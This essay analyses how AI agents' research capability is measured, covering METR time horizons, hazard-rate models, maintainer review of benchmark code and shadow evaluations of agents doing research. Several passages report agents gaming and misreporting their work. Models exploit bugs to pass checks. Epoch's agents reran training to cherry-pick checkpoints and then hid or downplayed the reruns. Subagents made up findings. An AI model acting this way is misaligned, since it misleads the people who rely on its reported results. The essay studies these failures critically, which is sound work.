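Sosa's terms help to explain why the three figures are so far apart, because whether a run is a success depends on which aim we judge it by. A run that exploits a bug is usually not lucky, since finding the bug takes skill. It may well be apt if the aim is to pass the checks, but it may not even be accurate if the aim is to write working software. A cheating run can also end with a correct answer that the model didn't work out, in which case it is accurate but gives no evidence of the competence the test was supposed to measure.

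How we count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly three times, and cheating five times. Its success rate is 2 in 10 if cheating counts as failure, 7 in 10 if it counts as success, and 2 in 5 if we exclude the cheating runs. The task is too long for the model's 50% horizon under the first and third methods, but well within it under the second.

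We can't tell whether the model would have succeeded in the five cheating runs if it had been unable to cheat, so its success rate without cheating is somewhere between 20% and 70%. Discarding those runs is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding them removes mostly failures and makes the model look better than it is. Discarding cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

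METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

For forecasts of research, counting cheating as failure seems the best of the three, because an open question has no stored answer for an agent to find. An agent can still produce a worthless result by exploiting a badly chosen measure of progress, but that is a good reason to count it as a failure. The 11.3-hour figure may still underestimate the model's capability, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the cheating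 depends partly on how the model was instructed, and better instructions could raise the score without any change in skill.

### Whose ideas went into GPT-6 Astra?

With joint work, unlike with cheating, it is often clear that there was an achievement but hard to decide whose it was. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. The same day, it published a report that included interviews with its researchers about where the main ideas behind the two models had come from.

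The answers differed by team. The pre-training researchers work on the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every idea they named as central and said AI models had helped implement those ideas, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another took credit for the main idea but said it had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training researchers, who shape a model's behaviour after that first stage, and the safety monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for both models.

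This is some evidence, though not strong, that AI in one team went from carrying out ideas to contributing them within a couple of months. It comes from a few people's memories, and after a long conversation it can be hard to remember who suggested what. Researchers may also have a motive to keep the credit, while a company that sells the agent has a motive to share it with the agent.

In the second researcher's account, it is hard to say who deserves the credit, because the idea didn't work well without the change, and without the idea there would have been nothing to change. Jennifer Lackey (2007) raised a similar problem with the example of a visitor who arrives in Chicago and asks a passer-by for directions to a famous tower. The visitor ends up knowing the way, but most of the credit seems to belong to the passer-by. Sosa answers that a success can come from a competence that several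 people share, each having only part of it. By that standard, the idea was an apt performance by the researcher and Codex together, though it doesn't follow that either could have done it alone.

The researchers thought they were still better than AI at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One pre-training researcher agreed but was not at all confident that this advantage would last long. Infobae adds that others complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality work that somebody had to review closely before scaling it up. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says the same OpenAI report describes assignments that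 appeared finished but contained mistakes that took substantial human work to correct.

In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll measured the model's value to people who supply the judgment themselves, and an assistant can be extremely valuable to them even if it can't supply that judgment.

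### The disputed enzymes

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company had asked agents to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours picking out 3,500 candidates and narrowing them to the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and reported it for human review. Anthropic estimated that such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks to months, and said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

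Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had also used Claude for much of his work, and had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about the enzymes. Both groups had used the same data from a 2022 experiment to support their findings.

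In Ryle's terms, the first question is what was found. The pattern appears to be real, and Mestre's claim to have seen it earlier supports that. But nobody has shown what the system does, let alone that it can edit genes, so "found a gene-editing tool" would be false at this point. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the underlying enzyme, and claims only that Claude recognized the repeats beside it and what they might mean.

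Whether Claude was first is a separate question from whether it succeeded through its own competence. A student who proves a theorem without knowing that somebody proved it a century ago has still proved it, and has shown the same skill as if it were new. If Claude found the pattern independently, the finding is evidence of its competence even though Mestre was four years earlier.

Mestre doubts that the finding was independent and offers two explanations. One is that information from his work somehow reached the model through training. Anthropic denies this, saying that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. Mestre says he can't demonstrate that the company took his work. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested, which Anthropic's denial doesn't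 address. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from, but they have not published the exact prompts.

Outside scientists disagree about how much human direction mattered. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and domain experts, and that the lead author once worked in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks agents are very good at tedious work when experts organise it. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real shift, because the system received a broad instruction and had to identify what was interesting in the data on its own.

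Each account leads to a different prediction. If Claude was repeating what it had absorbed from Mestre, it will do much worse on enzymes that nobody has studied. If the experts' direction was decisive, a similar search should work for other expert teams but less well for amateurs. If Claude did most of the work, even a user with little expertise should get comparable results. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the prompts, which independent biologists could then give to a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts. Until someone runs such a test, coincidence remains a reasonable explanation of the overlap, since both groups were searching public data for the same kind of enzyme, and Mestre allows that coincidences happen. The degree of human direction is harder to judge from outside.

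### When credit matters to a forecast

Somebody who wants to know how fast biologists with Claude will find new enzymes can count the enzymes found so far, without deciding who deserves the credit. Likewise, if OpenAI's researchers and Codex together produce good ideas twice as fast as before, a forecast for the two together can use that rate. Credit matters when the forecast is about a different mixture of humans and AI from the one that produced the record, especially when it is about AI working alone.

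Even a fair division of credit can mislead here. Suppose that a researcher alone produces one useful result a month, an AI system alone produces none, and the two together produce four. Taking away the AI loses three results, and taking away the researcher loses four, so the two contributions measured this way add up to seven, which is more than the total. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to make the shares add up in 1953. We imagine the partners joining one after the other, work out what each adds on joining, and average over the possible orders:

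researcher's share = ½(1 − 0) + ½(4 − 0) = 2.5

AI's share = ½(0 − 0) + ½(4 − 1) = 1.5

The AI gets 37.5% of the credit, or 1.5 results a month, which seems a reasonable way to divide a bonus. But on its own it would produce no results. To predict what happens without the humans, we need to know whether the AI can supply the parts of the competence that they were supplying.

Evidence from inside the companies rarely answers that directly. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. This suggests that the agents are worth a great deal to a team that keeps most of its people, but not what they could achieve without those people. Fortune (2026) reported that in September, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Some of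 those interventions may have rescued a task that was about to fail, while others may only have saved the agent an hour. If all were rescues, more than half of the successes would have been failures without human help, and if none were, the agents would still have succeeded, but more slowly. OpenAI could find out by withholding help from a random sample of tasks and seeing how many still succeed. That test would not cover the decisions people made before the tasks began, including which problems were worth giving to an agent.

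## Why ability at the parts may not finish the project

Agents may need more human help on longer tasks simply because longer tasks give them more chances to go wrong. Suppose a project has 50 steps that must all be done correctly, and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, regardless of how the earlier steps went. The agent would look highly capable on a test of any single step, but its chance of finishing the project would be 0.95^50, or about 8%.

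### Making mistakes and repairing them

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors. It still makes an error on one step in twenty, but only a fifth of those errors remain, so its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 and its chance of finishing the project to 0.99^50, or about 61%. A more skilful agent that gets 97% of steps right but never notices a mistake would finish only 22% of the time. Over a long project, error recovery can matter more than accuracy on the first try, and a benchmark of short, separate questions gives an agent little opportunity to show it can recover.

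*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses similar arithmetic to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can hide progress. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that to 138. A test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point, so progress might seem to have stalled.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, but real steps often aren't. The same paper found that language models make more mistakes when the text they are working from already contains their own mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering reduced it. An uncorrected error can therefore do more damage than the formula implies. The formula is also too pessimistic in one way, because many projects can succeed despite small mistakes, such as a misspelt label on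 a chart.

### A half-life for agents

It is hard to say how many steps a real project has. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring tasks in the time they take a person, and by assuming that each agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given that the agent hasn't failed yet. If it is constant, success decays in the same way as a radioactive material:

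S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the agent's 50% horizon, or half-life. Solving 0.8 = 2^(−t/h) gives an 80% horizon of t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of h, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of seven hours could therefore complete only tasks of up to about six minutes with 99% reliability.

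The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may still fail at a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right. Ord found that the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. He took this as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks in a row, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

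For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio of 0.25 is not far from the 0.32 expected under a constant hazard rate. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, fits much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's old set of tasks, the model had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. A constant hazard rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

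Tasks of mixed difficulty could produce this misfit even if the agent's hazard rate is constant within every task. Suppose its half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80% horizon about 28 minutes, very close to what METR measured. Failures on the hard tasks pull the average success rate below 80% within half an hour, while the easy tasks keep it above 50% for hours. Ord himself raised this possibility in a footnote.

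METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some direct evidence that how long a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

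Some of the misfit may also be noise. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, and at the bottom of that range the ratio would be 0.25 again. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old set had just 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. METR also derives both horizons from a single curve fitted to each model's results, so a model that improves on long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR (2026) expects errors in the human task times to bias the 80% horizons down and the best models' 50% horizons up, which would exaggerate the difference.

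Statisticians who allow for mixed difficulty disagree on how to correct the 80% figures. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model, which also allows for mixed difficulty, had made them about twice as long. He thought the difference might come from tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured. Such estimates are often far off.

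### Do agents get safer as they go?

If agents recovered well from mistakes, we might expect their hazard rate to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) looked for this by fitting METR's data with a more flexible curve,

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard rate falls over the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and suggested that people are better at correcting their errors. This persuaded Ord, who gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

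But a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall when it doesn't. Agents fail early on the hard tasks, so the successes at longer lengths come mostly from the easy ones, and the average failure rate drops even though no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even exact measurements of curves like METR's and Hamilton's can't rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

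We can learn more by running the same task several times. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its attempts at three-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao used this kind of difference and found no evidence that the hazard rate falls. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if errors accumulated.

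Zhao's paper is a preprint by one author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't test. In METR's newer data, the rise also disappears when the analysis covers only tasks that people completed while being timed. So we don't yet know whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task cut off at several different lengths, which would separate the effect of the agent's behaviour from the effect of the choice of tasks.

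Someone who delegates work may care more about whether failures are random or come from tasks the agent can't do. Trying again helps with random failures but wastes money on tasks the agent can't do. A project that contains one such task stalls there, however good the agent is at the rest. If one task in twenty is beyond the agent, about 40% of ten-task projects contain at least one that it can't do.

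### The cost of checking

Even when an agent succeeds fairly often, delegating to it can take longer than doing the work by hand. Suppose a task takes a person 180 minutes. Giving it to an agent means spending 15 minutes specifying it and 45 minutes checking the result. If the result is wrong, the person throws it away and does the whole task. The expected human time, in minutes, is

15 + 45 + (1 − p) × 180

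where p is the agent's chance of success.

| Success rate | Specifying and checking | Expected time redoing | Total | Compared with 180 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 135 | 195 | 15 minutes lost |
| 50% | 60 | 90 | 150 | 30 minutes saved |
| 80% | 60 | 36 | 96 | 84 minutes saved |

An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time can do the task in the weakest sense of "can", but its user would be better off without it. Specifying the task and checking the result take a third as long as doing the task, so the agent has to succeed one time in three for the user to break even. If checking took two hours, the agent would have to succeed three times in four.

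The assumption about failures is pessimistic, because people can often salvage something from a failed attempt. If repairing one takes 90 minutes, the total at a 25% success rate falls from 195 minutes to about 128, and delegation is worthwhile. Another assumption is too optimistic, because checkers miss some failures. If an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks and a checker catches 90% of its failures, 2% of tasks still contain an undetected mistake. A project of 50 such tasks has only a 36% chance of containing none.

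METR says some work needs success rates of 98% or more before anyone would automate it, because a mistake is costly and hard to see. It also says that doubling an agent's time horizon, METR's measure of AI capability, doesn't double how much work people can hand over to it. Even if the agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix.

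Nobody has a good measurement of what agents can do at very high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve implies a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though both curves fit the available data about equally well.

### Passing the tests and being usable

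Programmers can do less checking themselves by writing automatic tests, which run new code and compare what it does with what it should do. Many coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the code passes such tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), the small study mentioned earlier, shows how much work that leaves for people. METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission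 usable, about a third of the time the original task had taken.

These projects have unusually strict standards, the agent's software was basic, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) therefore ran a larger study in which four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues, without being told who had written each change. Most of these had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal, so METR scored the agents relative to that 68%. Even so, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points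 lower under human review than on the automatic tests.

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their code, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The reasons for rejection also became less serious with each generation of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed the tests, while Claude Opus 4 more often passed them and fell short only on code quality, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved. There is weak evidence that scores under human review were rising more slowly than test scores, and it becomes weaker when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

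Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests can reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When the maintainers looked at code that had failed the tests on 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had wrongly rejected it.

The newest model in METR's study came out in September 2025, so the study's rates shouldn't be taken to describe the systems of late 2026. The rise in Anthropic's merged code suggests that a lot of code written with AI now passes whatever review the company applies, but the OpenAI assignments that looked finished and contained serious mistakes show that the problem remains. Benchmark designers have responded to it. According to AI Beat (2026), Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark with more than 20 open-source maintainers,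 who wrote marking schemes based on whether they would merge the code. If scores on such tests rise as fast as scores on the older ones, that would be good evidence that the gap between code that passes tests and code that is usable is narrowing.

### What a benchmark task leaves out

Human review makes the marking more realistic, but the tasks still differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's researchers listing five differences. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No other agents are involved. Few tasks require using a limited resource economically, and few penalize a single mistake heavily. The environment changes only when the agent changes it.

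Each of these matters in research. An agent on a benchmark can often run a hundred variations of an experiment and keep the best. At an AI company, those runs would take up computers that other people need, so somebody has to decide which few are worth running. The goal also stays the same on a benchmark, whereas a researcher may discover halfway through that the question was badly put. Lee adds that at work it's sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well.

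METR scored its tasks on 16 such features, which it called messiness. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, since the messier tasks are closer to real work. The figure comes from early 2025 models, so it is out of date as a measure of current ability. If messy tasks also tend to be longer, their length accounts for some of the low success rate.

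The human times need interpretation too. The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish an "eight-hour" task much sooner. None of the tasks involves going back and forth with another person, which METR admits makes very long horizons hard to define. A "three-year" horizon might mean that an agent could do a three-year project with regular comments from a manager, or that it could do one entirely alone. METR has no tasks that would distinguish these two very different abilities.

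A research project starts with choosing a question. In a benchmark, the designers have already chosen it and have usually checked that it has an answer. Agents that had to exercise this kind of judgment over whole projects have done less well than their benchmark scores would suggest.

### Work that splits into checkable pieces

A strong objection to much of this is that some very large jobs are easy to check, and agents already do them well. If a company wants to rewrite an old program in a new programming language, an agent can give both versions the same input and compare the results. It can build up thousands of tests this way, choose one that fails, fix the cause and run them all again. The agent doesn't need an overall plan, and mistakes do little harm because the next round of tests exposes them. In early 2026, some researchers estimated that agents had an even chance of completing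 jobs of this kind that would take a person months. At the time, METR's comparable figure for the best model on METR's own tasks was about 12 hours.

A reliable check on every piece of a job can stop errors from compounding. Suppose a job has 50 pieces and an agent gets each piece right only half the time. Without checks, its chance of getting all 50 right is less than one in a quadrillion. If a perfect test checks each piece and the agent tries again after every failure, it will almost certainly finish, after about 100 attempts on average. Starting each piece afresh may also help because the agent no longer sees its old mistakes.

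The result then depends on how well the tests catch wrong pieces. If they accept every correct piece and one in ten of the wrong ones, about 9% of the accepted pieces are wrong, and the chance that all 50 are right is below 1%. If they accept only one in a hundred of the wrong ones, the chance is about 61%. METR's maintainers found problems in many changes that had passed the tests, though often the problem was poor style that wouldn't stop the program from working. A large program built this way might pass every test and still be unreliable in situations the tests don't cover, or be so badly organised that nobody can maintain it.

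Arguably, a job like this isn't really long. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. By the same reasoning, if a large team of people who knew little about the project could rewrite the program by each fixing a few failing tests, the job's true length might be a few days rather than many months. That would make the agents' success less surprising but no less useful, since the company still gets its new program.

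How far the reply applies to AI research depends on how much of that research splits up like this. Making software run faster does, because an agent can time each version and check that the output hasn't changed. Debugging a complex system, METR's own example of a truly long task, is harder to split up because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Some questions have pieces that are easy to describe but very expensive to check, such as whether a new training method works in a full-scale training run.

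## What AI agents achieve when given a whole research problem

Testing agents on research that can't be split into checkable pieces requires someone to judge the finished work, and the usual judges are unreliable. Scientific conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers assess each paper. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees assess the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and NeurIPS would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had repeated the process.

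A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of being accepted, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten weak papers will be. So it's hard to draw conclusions from a case like AI Scientist-v2, a system that got one of three papers past the reviewers of a conference workshop in 2025.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore devised the "shadow evaluation". They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

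### Two questions and six days

The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was about TabPFN, a model that predicts one column of a table from the others after seeing some completed rows. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when new data made TabPFN less accurate, but not when the data merely looked different. The alarm had to work before anyone knew the right answers.

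Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), its own computer and web access. It could start subagents to handle parts of the work, check its remaining money and time at any point, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The team extended the five-day deadline to six days because both agents had handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated a weak reject.

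The human authors scored the papers from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would. The personality paper got a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper got a 1 (strong reject).

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personality paper and found many of its choices arbitrary. The agent had hand-picked five traits, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured them mainly by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary. But it had also trained the model on text typical of each trait, so the model might have learned the words without changing in any deeper way.

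The TabPFN paper's problem was worse, because the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper also proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs. The alarm beat two established methods on artificially altered data, but on real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Nguyen thought the alarm was essentially a method someone else had already published.

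The agents did much better at engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled ideas the reviewers had early on themselves. One agent also made a small discovery that interested Africa. Training a model on narrowly harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training it only on the *style* of such answers didn't have this effect.

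### Where the runs went wrong

The team had learned from trial runs that agents settled on an approach too soon, so it told them to explore for 48 hours before writing. An agent could skip the rest of that period if a subagent judged that it had explored enough. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It got some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours.

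The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours based on small tests, and never changed its approach in the more than 100 hours that remained. If a small test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that gives up on an idea after one negative result will discard about seven in ten good ideas. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so giving up this quickly pushed them towards their least interesting ones.

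The agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but contained little of substance. Another, more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited its opinion in their final reports.

According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

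### Missing ability or unused ability?

Some of these failures came from a missing ability, and others from an ability that the agents had but didn't use.

Exceeding the page limit is the easiest failure to classify. An agent that can produce a formatted paper can surely count its pages, so it had the ability and didn't use it. A program that rejected papers longer than nine pages would probably fix this. The same goes for a paid review that one of the agents never requested, although its instructions told it to. Kirgis and colleagues think such instructions got lost when the agents compressed their records of earlier work to make room for more.

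A later run suggests that the unspent money was a different kind of problem. The team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to test one at scale, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Spending too little and spending too fast both suggest that the agents had a poor sense of how much work a budget would buy. They probably lack this ability, though a human manager or a well-designed schedule could partly make up for it.

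The agents' response to criticism is a mixture of the two. The AI reviewer noticed many of the flaws that the human experts noticed, including the hand-picked traits, so the system as a whole could find them. But the reviewer listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. The system seems to have been unable to tell which criticisms were fatal. Since both papers were poor, we also can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

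The reason neither agent started over is less clear. Both already used subagents for other jobs, and could have given a fresh one the question without any record of the failed attempts. The task also required a paper and gave them no way to report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. These are reasons to think the agents were able to start over. On the other hand, the team tried hard to bring out this ability, with little success. It added instructions about exploration and asked Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to redesign the set-up so that the failures from the trial runs would not recur.

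Models also seem to struggle to learn from experience in a test described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), where they play a complex board game repeatedly. Kirgis and colleagues add that leading models, including Opus 4.8, did not improve over 30 games even when they could keep notes on what they had learned. An agent that learns little from its failures will have trouble knowing when to give up on a research approach and what to try next.

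The collaborators disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or stuck to an early belief. The agents' first ideas were good, which counts against a general lack of creativity, but they couldn't invent a better experiment after the first one gave disappointing results.

### How much two papers can tell us

The study is small, with two main runs, two trial runs and the run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own way of answering the question. The core team made many decisions that could have affected the outcome, and its members point out that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others can check their interpretation.

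The set-up may also have held the agents back. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, and each restart erased some of the agent's memory of the project. But the run with fewer restarts had similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, also failed to run large enough experiments or contribute anything new, although it found and used a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data. More reasoning also helped. The trial runs, with reasoning switched off, had produced papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the reviewers.

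A more serious limitation is the lack of a human comparison. The agents had six days, while the original researchers had months and used far more GPU time. We don't know how many human researchers would write an acceptable paper in six days. But the agents had to answer only one part of each original project, and they left time and money unused, so a lack of resources is unlikely to be the main explanation for their results. More time also would not have fixed the mistake of concluding from a few failed signals that none could work.

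### Trying to match a human invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in October, describes a test that removes the objection that the agents failed because nobody told them exactly what would count as success. Epoch asked agents to invent a new way of training a language model further and scored the results automatically. It compared them with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

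Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. The lower figure is more useful to a company that pays for its computers by the hour.

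Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). For example, if a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, so it will look like an improvement over a baseline that ran once. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out.

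The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better than Epoch's. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. Subagents made up or misreported findings five times, but the main agent caught every case. Epoch's agents behaved worse possibly because they were trying to raise a score, which is easier to inflate than an expert's opinion. If so, the automatic scoring that makes research easy to check also gives agents something to exploit, so people still have to read the work.

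Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. These models had the idea, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole reason they fell short.

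This is one test of one invention, and Epoch chose an invention that had worked. Many people try to improve training methods and fail, and most of their failures go unpublished, so a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its failure may reflect those limits more than what the underlying model can do. The limits are also why Kirgis and colleagues could not test it on their two research questions. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models do far better on the task than models would have a year earlier.

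### Where agents have beaten people

Agents have done much better in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible. One track counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's weights, and to some related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the company let two agents work on this track for about two weeks on its idle computers. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours over about 10,000 runs. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and the better one, running Claude Opus 4.7, reached 2,930.

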